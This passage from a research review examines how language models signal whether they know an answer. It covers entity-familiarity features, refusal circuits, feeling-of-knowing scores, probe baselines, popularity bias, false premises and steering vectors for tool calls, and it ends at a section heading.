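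Ferrando and colleagues gave every feature a separation score: the share of known entities that activate it at the last token of the name, minus the share of unknown ones. A feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. They took each feature's lowest score across the four types of entity and kept the feature whose lowest score was highest, which rules out a feature that only recognises basketball players. They did the same for unknown entities, and excluded features that were often active on random text.

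The features that best separated known from unknown entities were in the middle layers. The known-entity feature was active on LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*. The unknown-entity feature was active on the made-up player Wilson Brown and on altered names such as "20 Angry Men", "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine" (from the Beatles' "Yellow Submarine"). The signal therefore depends on the whole name, not just on how common its words are.

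Steering showed that these features affect behaviour. On 100 questions about unknown entities, the chat version of the smaller model declined some and invented answers to others. When the researchers added the unknown-entity direction to its hidden states, it declined almost all 100. Adding the same direction also made it decline a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-entity direction made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had declined to discuss without steering. Across the whole set, however, this direction reduced refusals only slightly. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

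The added directions were about twice as long as the hidden states, so these results show the signal's effect at an unnatural strength. Removing the signal gives better evidence of its normal role. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers changed the weights so that no part of the model could write along the unknown-entity direction. They had found this direction in the base model, before the training that teaches a chat model to decline. That training seems to have connected refusal to an existing recognition signal.

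The signal also affects recall. In Gemma 2, early layers gather information about a name at its last token, and attention heads in later layers (components that copy information between tokens) extract the requested attribute from that token. These heads attend more to known names. Adding the unknown-entity direction to a famous name reduced their attention, and adding the known-entity direction increased it. This resembles the two-stage account of human judgement, in which familiarity determines whether a search begins. Because steering the recognition signal also changes the model's access to the answer, the refusals it causes may not come from familiarity alone.

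Ferrando and colleagues also asked the model directly whether it was sure it knew each entity. It leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities, and steering shifted that answer only a little. The feature therefore strongly affects whether the model declines to answer, but only weakly affects what it reports about its own knowledge.

### A default towards declining

In 2025, researchers traced a fuller version of this mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They mapped which features raised or lowered the activity of others on a given prompt. One prompt asked which sport Michael Batkin plays. No well-known athlete has that name, and the model apologised and said it had no record of such a person.

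The refusal came from a group of "can't answer" features. Features that are active on almost any chat prompt switch this group on, so the model tends to decline by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this tendency. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppress both the "can't answer" and unfamiliar-name features, and the model answers "basketball". Without the chat format, the same model completed the sentence about Batkin with "pickleball", so the default is specific to the assistant's behaviour rather than a property of text prediction in general.

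The researchers tested the circuit by changing the activity of its parts. Strengthening the known-answer features on the Batkin prompt made the model name an apparently random sport, and in one case chess. Weakening them on the Jordan prompt sometimes produced a hedge. However, switching on the unfamiliar-name features alone did not make the model decline the Jordan question, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The circuit is probably one part of a larger mechanism.

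The same circuit can fail without intervention. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the model declined without suppression.

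In the Karpathy case, a familiar name led the model to answer a question without knowing the answer. The case doesn't isolate the effect of familiarity, though, because related but wrong information may also have contributed. Karpathy is known for work on deep learning, and the model's wrong answer is one of the best-known papers in that field. Similarly, thinking of several wrong states made people more confident about where Yale is.

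### Models that attempt an answer by default

Some models do not decline to answer by default. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested three small models on 784 questions about well-known facts, obscure facts that were probably in the training data, and events after the models' training cutoff. When asked one of the obscure questions, who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars, Qwen3-1.7B confidently gave the wrong name.

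All 147 questions that Qwen3-1.7B declined were about events after its cutoff. It declined none of the obscure questions and got about two-thirds of them wrong. Kazei concludes that this model attempts an answer by default and declines when something in the question, such as a recent year, suggests that the event is too new. Several autoencoder features marked an upcoming refusal, but none marked an upcoming wrong answer, which is consistent with wrong answers being ordinary attempts made without the fact. The search covered only one autoencoder at one layer, so it could have missed a signal for wrong answers.

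Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5% of the post-cutoff questions that it failed to answer correctly, so Kazei groups it with Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. This conclusion is less secure because nearly every post-cutoff question named a year, and Llama may also have been reacting to the date, only more consistently than Qwen. A high refusal rate on unfamiliar people from before the cutoff would be better evidence that Llama declines by default and that familiar names switch this default off.

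In Kazei's steering experiments, adding a refusal direction to Qwen3-1.7B made 97% of 30 wrong answers open with words typical of its refusals, such as "As of", but only 30% became refusals. The rest still gave an answer. Forcing the model to start with the same words, without changing its hidden states, produced refusals about as often. Subtracting the direction turned most refusals into wrong answers and left 93% of correct answers correct. The direction seems to control how the reply begins and to have little effect on whether the fact is available. This affects how to read the earlier results from Ferrando and colleagues, who counted refusals by searching replies for stock phrases. That method can count a reply as a refusal even if an answer follows.

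### A yes/no score for the feeling of knowing

Declining is an indirect measure of what a model can answer, so some researchers ask for the judgement itself. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, ask a model whether it can answer a question correctly and read the probabilities of its next word. Their score is

J = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)).

If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" has 0.2, J is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. The researchers treat J above 0.5 as a judgement that the model can answer, and compare J with whether its answer is right. They call a "yes" followed by a wrong answer an illusion, and a "no" on a question the model would have got right an omission. J measures behaviour, and they don't claim that the model feels anything.

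Fu and colleagues used causal tracing to find where the yes/no judgement forms. They disrupted the judgement by corrupting the tokens that name the question's subject, then restored the original hidden states one layer at a time to see which layer brought the judgement back. In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the signal was strongest about two-thirds of the way through the network. Other researchers had previously placed factual recall about one-third of the way through. Fu and colleagues take the difference to suggest that the judgement operates on the model's knowledge and is not simply recall.

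Depth alone is weak evidence for this. Restoring the tokens of the question worked best in the early and middle layers, and the late effect came mainly from the tokens after it, where the model is about to produce its reply. Any yes/no output should show a similar pattern, because the model has to bring information to its final position before choosing a word. The comparison with recall also relies on an earlier study of different models. Tracing the factual answer and the judgement in the same model, with the same prompt format, would be a fairer test. There is some independent support from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, where training on facts mostly changed the early and middle layers, while training on judgements mostly changed the late ones.

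In the more informative experiment, Fu and colleagues taught seven models new facts by ordinary fine-tuning and measured how well J separated the questions each updated model could answer from those it couldn't. They then trained the updated models on the judgement itself.

| Model | Accuracy before → after learning facts | AUROC of J before | After learning facts | After facts, then judgement training |
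|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20% → 22% | 0.519 | 0.503 | 0.730 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% → 41% | 0.529 | 0.494 | 0.777 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% → 51% | 0.739 | 0.519 | 0.790 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% → 60% | 0.724 | 0.682 | 0.824 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66% → 72% | 0.762 | 0.766 | 0.830 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% → 72% | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.839 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 74% → 76% | 0.672 | 0.634 | 0.735 |

Every model became more accurate, but AUROC fell in six of the seven. The drop was large only for the 3B model. The two smallest models started close to chance, and the other losses were 0.042 or less, which could partly be noise between training runs. Qwen2.5-7B declined much more in the main experiment, which used a separate round of fact training. Its AUROC on new questions fell from 0.688 to 0.519, and its accuracy on them fell from 67% to 55%. The damage evidently depends on how the facts are taught.

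If J came from checking whether the answer is in memory, it should have kept up as the models learned new answers. The results count against a direct check, as Koriat's experiments did in people. They also fit the idea that J depends on features of the question, which stay the same when the model learns the answer. But fine-tuning may have disturbed how the models respond to yes/no prompts. The errors also went in both directions. Some models became more likely to deny that they could answer questions they would have got right, and larger Qwen models became more likely to claim answers they didn't have.

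Fu and colleagues also tested how J changes while a model reasons. They had Qwen2.5-7B write solutions to mathematics problems and asked for the judgement again after longer and longer portions of each solution. J moved towards 1 for problems that ended in "yes" and towards 0 for those that ended in "no". The AUROC also rose, but it measured how well J predicted the model's final judgement, not whether the solution was right. Some rise is unavoidable, because by the end J is computed from the same two probabilities that determine the final "yes" or "no". The test therefore shows that the model became more certain, but a comparison with the correct solutions would be needed to show that it also became more accurate.

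Their remedy trains the model's knowledge separately from its judgement of whether it can answer. It first takes the model's own sampled answers and corrects only the wrong part, which disturbs the judgement less than ordinary fine-tuning does. A separate set of added weights then learns to predict whether the model will answer correctly at several points during that training, so the same question can change from unanswerable to answerable. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards the model for a right judgement followed by a right answer or a valid explanation of why it can't give one. On new questions, AUROC rose from 0.688 in the original Qwen2.5-7B to 0.809, and accuracy rose from 67% to 69%. The final model still predicted that it could answer 43% of the questions it got wrong. An existing method reached an AUROC of 0.810 on the original model without any new facts, although accuracy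 dropped to 62%, so the remedy's main advantage is keeping the judgement up to date. When the researchers froze the judgement weights after one round of new facts, AUROC fell from 0.798 to 0.754 over the next two rounds, but it stayed near 0.80 when they retrained the weights each time.

### What the question alone gives away

A signal can predict a model's success without containing any information about the model. Suppose a test has 50 questions about famous people and 50 about obscure ones, and a model correctly answers 40 of the famous questions and 15 of the obscure ones. A score based only on whether the person is famous would be high for 40 of the 55 questions the model gets right (73%) and 10 of the 45 it gets wrong (22%). Its AUROC would be (1 + 0.73 − 0.22)/2, or about 0.75. But the score would be the same for every famous person, so it couldn't be used to predict which of the famous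 questions the model can answer.

To show that a hidden state contains self-knowledge, researchers need to compare a probe that reads the hidden state with predictors that don't use it. A small text encoder, which turns the question into a list of numbers, can account for topic and wording. Popularity counts, such as page views for the person in the question, can account for fame. A different language model can account for what such models generally learn from public text. Each predictor controls for a different explanation, so a probe that beats one may still lose to another.

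Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) ran this control in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, using a text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters. From the question alone, the encoder predicted whether LLaMA-3-8B would answer correctly, with an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets. It could do this partly because models are better at some subjects than others, and because a question with two possible answers is easy to get right by luck.

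The encoder scored highest, 0.83, on ParaRel, a set of simple factual questions whose difficulty varies a lot by subject. A probe on LLaMA's hidden states scored 0.89 there. On subjects absent from both predictors' training data, the encoder fell to 0.58 and the probe to 0.70, so the probe's advantage doubled from 0.06 to about 0.13. Hidden states therefore contain something that a small encoder cannot recover from the question. That could still be familiarity, because such a small encoder has little information about which names are famous.

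In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) compared their probe with a stronger baseline, a large commercial embedding of the question from OpenAI. They ran six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and recorded the hidden state at the end of each question. Their probe was the difference between the average hidden state for questions the model went on to answer correctly and the average for those it got wrong.

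On TriviaQA, the general trivia set the researchers used to fit both predictors, the embedding outperformed the probe for five of the six models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the embedding scored 0.85 and the probe 0.80. When the researchers applied both predictors to new kinds of factual question without refitting them, the probe did better for every model on the birth years of notable people and the countries of cities, and for all but one model on Olympic medals. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, neither predictor did much better than chance.

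Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the hidden state contains a signal of the model's own competence. The better transfer from trivia to birth years shows that the probe isn't relying only on the quirks of trivia questions, but a general signal of how famous a name is should transfer just as well. The extreme cases are consistent with a fame signal. For Mistral 7B, the right answers with the highest scores were about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, and the confident errors included answers about A. A. Milne and the painter Kazimir Malevich, with the Malevich answer off by a year. Replies of "I don't know" had the lowest scores, so the probe's direction also tracks whether a model attempts an answer.

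In earlier work, Gottesman and Geva (2024) trained probes on a model's hidden states for an entity's name, without including a question. They found, as Ferrando and colleagues describe it, that the probes' scores track how accurately the model answers questions about that entity. These scores can help a system decide which subjects to look up, but they are the same for easy and hard questions about the same person, so they can't show whether the model has access to a particular answer.

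The strictest test of a model's signals about its own success is whether other language models can predict that success equally well. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) had models predict their own and each other's success, and reports no consistent advantage for self-prediction, either after training the predictors or in a test without training. That test paired five target models with five predicting models, including pairs in which a model predicted its own success. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compared probes on a model's own hidden states with probes on another model's hidden states and on text embeddings. Across full test sets, the model's own hidden states had a small advantage over the embeddings on factual questions and none in mathematics. In two of the three models, the model's own hidden states were no better on factual questions than another model's.

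These comparisons are limited because language models learn from similar text and tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. If two models both succeed or both fail on 90 of 100 questions, a predictor that perfectly predicts one model's results is also right about the other model on those 90, so self-knowledge could improve predictions on only the remaining 10. The questions that only one model gets right are a better test, because a predictor that reads the other model, or only the text, can't rely on what both models find easy.

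Kazei's results suggest that the outcome also depends on the model. In predicting whether Qwen3-1.7B would decline or answer wrongly, a probe on its hidden states was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than the best predictor based on the question's text and category. In predicting whether an answer would be right, the probe's advantage was at most 3 points, which was within the noise. Kazei points out that declining is the model's own act, so its hidden states must contain the decision somewhere, while whether an answer is right also depends on facts outside the model.

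On PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, the probe's advantage in predicting right answers was 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B but 24.9 for Llama 3.2 3B. The larger Qwen3-4B had an advantage of only 5.8 points, so size doesn't explain the gap. Kazei suggests that Meta strengthened the signal in Llama, partly by training the model to decline questions it had answered confidently and wrongly. The rival predictors used words, length, dates and similar features but no popularity counts, so Llama's hidden states may partly reflect how well known each entity is.

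### Which signals show access to an answer

The known-entity features are the clearest evidence of cue familiarity. They become active even in sentences that contain no question, such as a remark about having just watched *12 Angry Men*, so they can't depend on whether the model can access a particular requested fact. Their labels don't show whether they track how often the model has encountered a name or how many facts it has stored about that entity. In either case, they respond to the entity rather than the answer, and steering them changes whether the model declines to answer.

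It is not yet clear whether the yes/no score J and the probes at the end of a question measure familiarity or access. Both are taken after the model has read which fact it needs, so they could reflect access, but they could also reflect a famous name or an easy topic. Judgement training doesn't resolve this for J, because although it raised the smallest Qwen model's AUROC from 0.50 to 0.73, Seo and colleagues' encoder achieved about the same on several datasets without any access to the model it was predicting.

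Even a probe that reads the answer may not detect whether it is true. Models usually endorse right answers and reject wrong ones, so Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, examined cases where the model confidently misjudged the answer. Probes fitted to correctness often gave higher scores to wrong answers that the model endorsed than to right answers that it rejected. In four models with up to 14 billion parameters, a direction for endorsement carried over between mathematics and factual recall, but a direction for correctness did not.

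Comparing several attempts at the same question is a better test for access, because the wording, the topic and the fame of the name stay the same. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) does this with models that repeatedly pass their hidden states through the same layers. It examines replies after 48 tokens, excluding those that have already stated an answer. Across different questions, adding hidden states to a predictor that used question features and the probabilities of the words written so far raised its AUROC by about 0.05. For telling right from wrong attempts at the same question, the hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.74, while the predictor without them was close to chance.

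Familiarity with the question can't explain a difference between two attempts at it. But the 0.74 result comes from only 73 pairs, and on a second set the right attempt stated its answer later than the wrong one in 78% of pairs. The probe may therefore be detecting how soon the model will state its answer. It also reads a reply that is already under way, which is too late to help a model decide whether to search before answering.

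## Familiar questions that models cannot answer

Studies of hidden states have not settled whether a model's early signals reflect a familiar name or access to an answer. Another approach is to examine the model's responses to questions where only one of the two is present. Some of these questions ask for an obscure fact about a famous person, attach a famous name to something that never happened, or ask about a fact that has changed since the model's training. Others are about an obscure subject, but the model can answer them.

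### Popular wrong answers

In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) tested six models on questions from Wikidata about who directed a film (10,964 questions), who performed a song (2,157) and in which city a basketball player was born (13,309). The models were Llama-3-8B, Qwen2-7B, three sizes of Qwen2.5 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers measured confidence as the average probability a model gave to the tokens of its answer. Confidence was often far too high. For example, Qwen2-7B got 10% of the birthplaces right with an average confidence of 75%.

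The researchers couldn't inspect the models' training data, so they used Wikipedia as a stand-in. They measured an entity's popularity by how many language editions cover it, and the link between two entities by how many articles mention both.

In the five models other than GPT-3.5, the wrong answer was more popular than the right one in 48–64% of errors on films, 44–60% on songs and 69–79% on birthplaces. If a model picked wrong directors at random from the same pool as the right ones, about half would be more popular than the right ones. The birthplace figures are therefore strong evidence that models favour famous answers, but the film and song figures are weak evidence. For birthplaces, GPT-3.5 kept naming the same big cities. Its median wrong city had pages in 186 languages, against 75 for the correct city. But its median wrong film director had pages in 5 languages, against 21 for the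 right one.

Ni and colleagues then used partial correlations to examine what confidence in wrong answers depended on. A partial correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together after removing the influence of the other measures. The table gives the range of these correlations across models.

| Questions | Link between subject and answer | Popularity of the answer | Popularity of the subject |
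|---|---|---|---|
| Films (six models) | 0.18 to 0.50 | −0.11 to 0.31 | 0.05 to 0.06 |
| Songs (six models) | 0.14 to 0.66 | −0.01 to 0.21 | −0.01 to 0.11 |
| Basketball (three models) | −0.10 to 0.04 | −0.10 to 0.10 | 0.16 to 0.17 |

For films and songs, every model's confidence was more closely related to the strength of the link between subject and answer than to the popularity of the film or song. This fits accessibility better than pure cue familiarity, because confidence depended on what the models retrieved in response to the question and not just on how well known its subject was. Larger Qwen2.5 models showed the same pattern.

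Basketball is the exception, as the link hardly mattered and models were slightly more confident about more famous players. Ni and colleagues point out that players and cities rarely appear in the same article, so the link varied too little to have much effect. Familiarity with the player may matter more when the model has almost nothing else to go on, but a correlation of 0.16 is weak evidence for that. The analysis also left out the Qwen2.5 models, which got only 4–8% of birthplaces right.

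The confidence measure favours the accessibility explanation because it comes from an answer the model has already written. It can't show whether a familiar name affected an earlier decision to attempt the question. Averaging over tokens also inflates confidence in famous names. If a model gives "Steven" a probability of 0.3 and then "Spielberg" 0.99, its measured confidence is about 0.65, although the probability of the full name is only about 0.3.

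Popularity can help correct overconfidence. The researchers trained a small network to predict whether an answer was right from the model's confidence and the three popularity measures. On average, expected calibration error fell from 0.356 to 0.050, though a network that used confidence alone reached 0.052. With the full network, average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254. Popularity also helped tell right answers from wrong ones, as including the link between subject and answer raised AUROC from 0.840 to 0.877. A system could use that link to decide when to search, but it would have to draft an answer first, because the link depends on the answer.

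### Facts that a model knows but does not use

A model can also know the relevant facts and still choose the more familiar option. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025) asked ten open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters to compare pairs of quantities, such as the lengths of the Danube and the Nile, and also to give each number separately. The models would have been right more often if they had based their choices on the numbers they gave.

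Fame is often a good guide to size. Everest, for example, is famous for being the highest mountain. The researchers therefore chose comparisons so that the more popular item was larger in exactly half of them. In the same way, they balanced the order of the two names, the names' association with words like "longest", and whether the model's own numbers gave the right ranking.

They measured each factor's effect as a ratio, dividing accuracy when the factor pointed to the right answer by accuracy when it pointed to the wrong one. The models did use popularity as a shortcut, but its effect was modest, with a ratio of about 1.1 to 1.25. A ratio of 1.2 could mean 60% accuracy when the larger item was the more famous one and 50% when it was not. The order of the names had a bigger effect, with a ratio of almost 2 for the smallest Qwen3 model. Having the right numbers had a ratio of around 1.5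 for the largest models.

The larger models also chose between strategies more sensibly. They tended to follow their own numerical estimates when these were accurate or far apart, while the smallest models followed theirs no more often in those cases than in others. Letting Qwen3 models reason first raised accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points, although the written reasoning often seemed to justify a choice already made.

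Tests of newer models found no general preference for famous names. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave models the names of two similar scientists and a description that fitted both except for one fact, which ruled one out. For example, a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" could be Enrico Fermi but not Albert Einstein. Across 2,925 questions with tools switched off, error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. GPT-5.2 made errors on 10–12%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 6% or 24%, depending on how much it reasoned. Gemini helped write the questions, so its low rate is less reliable.

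Models made many of these errors despite knowing the relevant facts. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoned little, it had correctly answered separate questions about both scientists in 61% of the cases it got wrong. Putting both scientists' profiles in the prompt cut the error rate to 3.4% or less for every model. A search that returned those profiles could therefore have helped even when the model already knew each fact.

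The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61% of questions, but every model made fewer errors on those questions than on the rest. GPT-5.2 with more reasoning got 8.2% of them wrong and 13.5% of the others. Hu and colleagues conclude that the shortcut is an association between a person and a particular attribute, not fame in general. These questions may also have been easier, because the deciding fact was about the wrong scientist and models know more about famous people. Lehmann and colleagues found a small popularity effect, but they controlled for what each model knew, so the two results are compatible.

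### False premises and invented names

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) proposes asking about the context of Winston Churchill's 1961 inaugural address, in which he supposedly said "Ask not what your country can do for you". John F. Kennedy gave that speech. Churchill's name and the line are both famous, so the question is familiar and a model can recall plenty of related material, but the only right response is to reject the premise.

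Models handle false claims much less accurately when a question takes them for granted more strongly. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, using a medium amount of reasoning, handled 79% of false claims correctly at the weakest level of presupposition and 30% at the strongest. For Qwen3-8B with reasoning, accuracy fell from 80% to 55%.

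The same thing happens with invented names. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) recombined pieces of real terms and names into more than 60,000 invented ones, such as "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival". They discarded any that appeared in a collection of 2.3 trillion tokens of text. They asked 21 models whether each thing existed, what it meant, and when and where it originated or took place. The table shows how often four of these models failed to abstain on invented names of events, works and places.

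| Model | Existence | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 8% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48% | 86% | 77% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 5% | 62% | 56% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 29% | 33% | 36% |

GPT-OSS-20B rarely accepted that an invented thing existed, but it usually answered when asked where the thing was. The names were equally unfamiliar in both cases, so familiarity can't explain the difference. Llama's low rates partly reflect general caution, since it also abstained relatively often on common, real things. Google has released newer models than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they may do better.

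A model may produce an answer about a name even when the name is unfamiliar and the model can access no facts about it. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) examines hidden states in Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, after sentences about real and invented inventors. Real names added relevant facts to the hidden states, such as alternating current for Tesla, while invented names added only fragments of the name. Both led to confident, specific answers, so the form of the sentence seems to have been enough to produce one.

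Smaller models differ widely in how they treat such questions. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested models on 110 questions with false premises. A model deployed on users' own devices invented an answer 69% of the time, compared with about 26% for a Gemma model and 13% for a Llama model. The on-device model declined fewer than 1% of 150 answerable questions.

False premises in real questions may be harder to detect than invented names. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) uses questions from Reddit, about a quarter of which rest on a false assumption. When asked directly whether the premise was sound, Qwen2.5-7B gave an average score of 0.93 for sound questions and 0.84 for false-premise ones. Signals that almost perfectly separated answerable from unanswerable questions in an older benchmark worked only moderately well on the Reddit questions. Much of their success on the benchmark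 came from differences in style and vocabulary between the two kinds of question.

### Changed facts and unfamiliar subjects

Questions about facts that have changed since training are harder still. If a country has elected a new leader since then, the model is familiar with both the country and the old leader, and it easily produces the old answer. Neither familiarity nor accessibility can reveal the problem. The model has to detect that the fact may be out of date. A word such as "current" in the question can signal this and trigger a search.

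There is little direct evidence on how familiarity affects such cases. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) examines models trained further on updated information. How often an entity appeared in the original training data best predicted whether a model learned or kept the update. Recall of updates about common entities improved briefly and then declined, while models barely learned updates about rare ones. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) finds that models fine-tuned to abstain on time-dependent questions still answer too many that they should decline.

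A model may search needlessly when it knows the answer but the subject is obscure. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked models trivia questions and, in separate conversations, whether they knew the answers. On the questions where each model said no, GPT-5.2 still answered correctly 54% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 77% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 82%. Claude said no to about 18% of the questions. If it searched only on those, it would search needlessly on about 15% of all questions and miss a needed search on about 4%. These figures show that models underestimate some of their knowledge, but they don't show that unfamiliar names are the reason.

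Two other findings link refusal more directly to familiarity. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports that when Gemma-4-12B was asked about 42 well-known athletes, its refusals were mainly about those with the weakest familiarity signal (AUROC 0.955). Steering famous names towards "unfamiliar" made it refuse more often. Jung and Gonen found that models treat rare things much like invented ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention rates for invented things had a correlation of 0.76 with those for rare things and 0.32 with those for common things. They did not check how often the models knew the answers about rare things, so some of those abstentions may have been justified.

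Unfamiliar material elsewhere in the prompt can also unsettle what a model knows. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 open models on true statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Each test statement came after 100 other statements presented as true. Some of these came from well-known fiction, such as the claim that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean, and others used invented names, such as "Norminsk".

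With invented names in the prompt, the median model stopped accepting about half of the true statements about cities. With familiar fiction, it stopped accepting only 27%. A similar gap appeared for word meanings, but the results for medicines were less clear. Probes retrained on hidden states, with the fictional or invented statements labelled as true, rejected fewer than 8% of the true statements they had previously accepted. The effect on answers may be larger partly because of how models interpreted the task, since "neither true nor false" was an option and 100 nonsensical claims in the prompt could make it seem more suitable.

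### The missing exposure test

These studies all measured answers, refusals or confidence, not tool calls. Whether a model calls a tool also depends on the prompt's tool-call default and the cost of searching. Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial chatbots often recognise that something is invented after a web search finds no match. This shows how a search can help, but it doesn't explain what makes a model run one.

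Most of the studies also compared names that were already familiar or unfamiliar, so other differences between the names could explain the results. The human experiment with rarely answered problems avoided this by varying exposure directly. An equivalent experiment would show a model a name without the requested fact and test whether it then searches less. No published study appears to have done this and counted the searches.

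Fu and colleagues came closest, using a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had trained to judge whether it could answer. They placed short texts before 1,460 questions, removing any that contained the answer, and measured J, the yes/no score for whether the model could answer. The texts had these effects:

| Text before the question | J | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.599 | 40.8% |
| Unrelated words | 0.184 | 42.4% |
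| Related words | 0.674 | 47.8% |
| Incorrect related sentences | 0.772 | 39.7% |

J was 0.49 higher with related words than with unrelated ones, mostly because unrelated words lowered it. Compared with no text, related words raised J by 0.075 and accuracy by 7 percentage points, so the extra confidence may have been justified. The incorrect sentences are better evidence of a false feeling of knowing, because J rose by 0.173 while accuracy fell slightly. But they supplied wrong material as well as familiar words, so they test accessibility more than cue familiarity. The experiment did not include a comparison with the untrained model, so the effect may also depend on the training.

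The same model's J was also higher when it kept giving the same wrong answer. On 1,149 questions it got wrong in all 16 attempts, J averaged 0.41 when its answers varied most and 0.81 when they varied least. Wrong answers learned in training can have a similar effect. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) finds that after training reinforces an invented fact, models become more likely to choose it over "none of the above". In both cases the model has a specific wrong answer to give, whereas the missing test would provide only a name.

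Such a test could use several hundred questions about obscure people that the model repeatedly fails to answer without tools. Before each question, the model would read one of three passages of equal length. One would be about somebody else, another would repeat the person's name without any facts about them, and the last would add related facts that don't help answer the question. The tool description and the wording of the question would stay the same.

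If the model searches less after seeing the repeated name than after the passage about somebody else, that would suggest cue familiarity. If it searches less only after the related facts, that would suggest accessibility. Researchers would also need to run every question without tools to check whether the passages help the model answer, which would be a good reason to search less. In Fu and colleagues' work, related words improved accuracy even though they didn't contain the answer.

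A name in the prompt differs somewhat from a name familiar from training, because the model still has access to the passage and can detect that it contains no useful facts. In a second version, researchers could train the model on documents that mention the name without the facts, then ask the question in a new conversation. This would be closer to the experiment in which people mistook names from the previous day's list for famous ones.

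## How an internal signal becomes a tool call

Counting searches, as the proposed experiment would, shows only the outcome of a model's decision. Many models make that decision with the first token they produce after the prompt, which is either a special token that opens a tool call or the start of an ordinary reply. Researchers can therefore measure a model's tendency to call a tool by the probability of the special token, and trace the computation behind it. They have good evidence that the prompt's format and the wording of the request have a large effect on the decision, but weaker evidence that it reflects what the model knows.

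### Changing one verb

To trace the decision, Gong and colleagues needed nearly identical prompts that led to different choices. They gave Qwen3-8B a coding task and a file-writing tool, and changed only the verb that opened the request. Action prompts used one of five verbs such as "write" or "build", and discussion prompts used one of five such as "discuss" or "explore". The researchers kept 500 pairs in which the action prompt produced a tool call and the discussion prompt produced text, then used 300 to find the mechanism and 200 to test it. These pairs can show how the model switches between the two choices, but because they were selected for switching, they don't measure how often changing the verb has this effect.

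The researchers located the decision by activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another. They ran a discussion prompt, replaced its hidden state at one layer and one token with the state from the matching action prompt, and let the model continue. The decision depended on the state at the verb in early layers and on the state at the prompt's last token in later layers. Copying only the last-token state at layer 24 of 36 made the model call the tool on every held-out discussion prompt.

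The tool-call vector μ is the average difference between the two states at that layer and token:

μ = (1/300) Σ (aᵢ − dᵢ),

where aᵢ is the hidden state for the action prompt in pair i and dᵢ is the one for the discussion prompt. Adding μ turns calls on and subtracting it turns them off. To measure how much of the verb's effect the vector reproduces, the researchers used the raw score that the model gives the call token before it converts scores to probabilities. This score averaged 32.28 for action prompts and 25.11 for discussion prompts, a gap of 7.17. Adding μ to the discussion prompts raised their score by 7.39, or 1.03 times the gap. Subtracting it from the action prompts lowered theirs by 7.48, or 1.04 times the gap. By this measure, the vector accounts for the whole effect of changing the verb.

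The vector also works outside coding. The researchers had to adjust its length for the search, database and email tools, but used it unchanged in long customer-support sessions for a telecoms company, with prompts of 5,385 to 15,690 tokens and 16 to 43 available tools. In these sessions, subtracting the vector stopped 37% of the model's calls, and adding it produced a call on 70% of turns where the model would otherwise have written text. A random vector of the same length changed the decision on at most 1.5% of turns. Subtracting the vector also stopped 93% of calls on 160 requests that contained no action verb, such as questions beginning "Is it true that".

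Gong and colleagues found similar vectors in six other models from the Qwen, Mistral and Granite families, although some transferred poorly. In the support sessions, adding the vector produced tool calls on 92% of text turns in Mistral-Small-3.2 but only 7.5% in Qwen3.5-4B. Even where the vector works well, it acts late, after the model has read the request. Different reasons for calling a tool could all affect the same late state, so controlling that state does little to identify the reason for a call.

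### A default that some requests suppress

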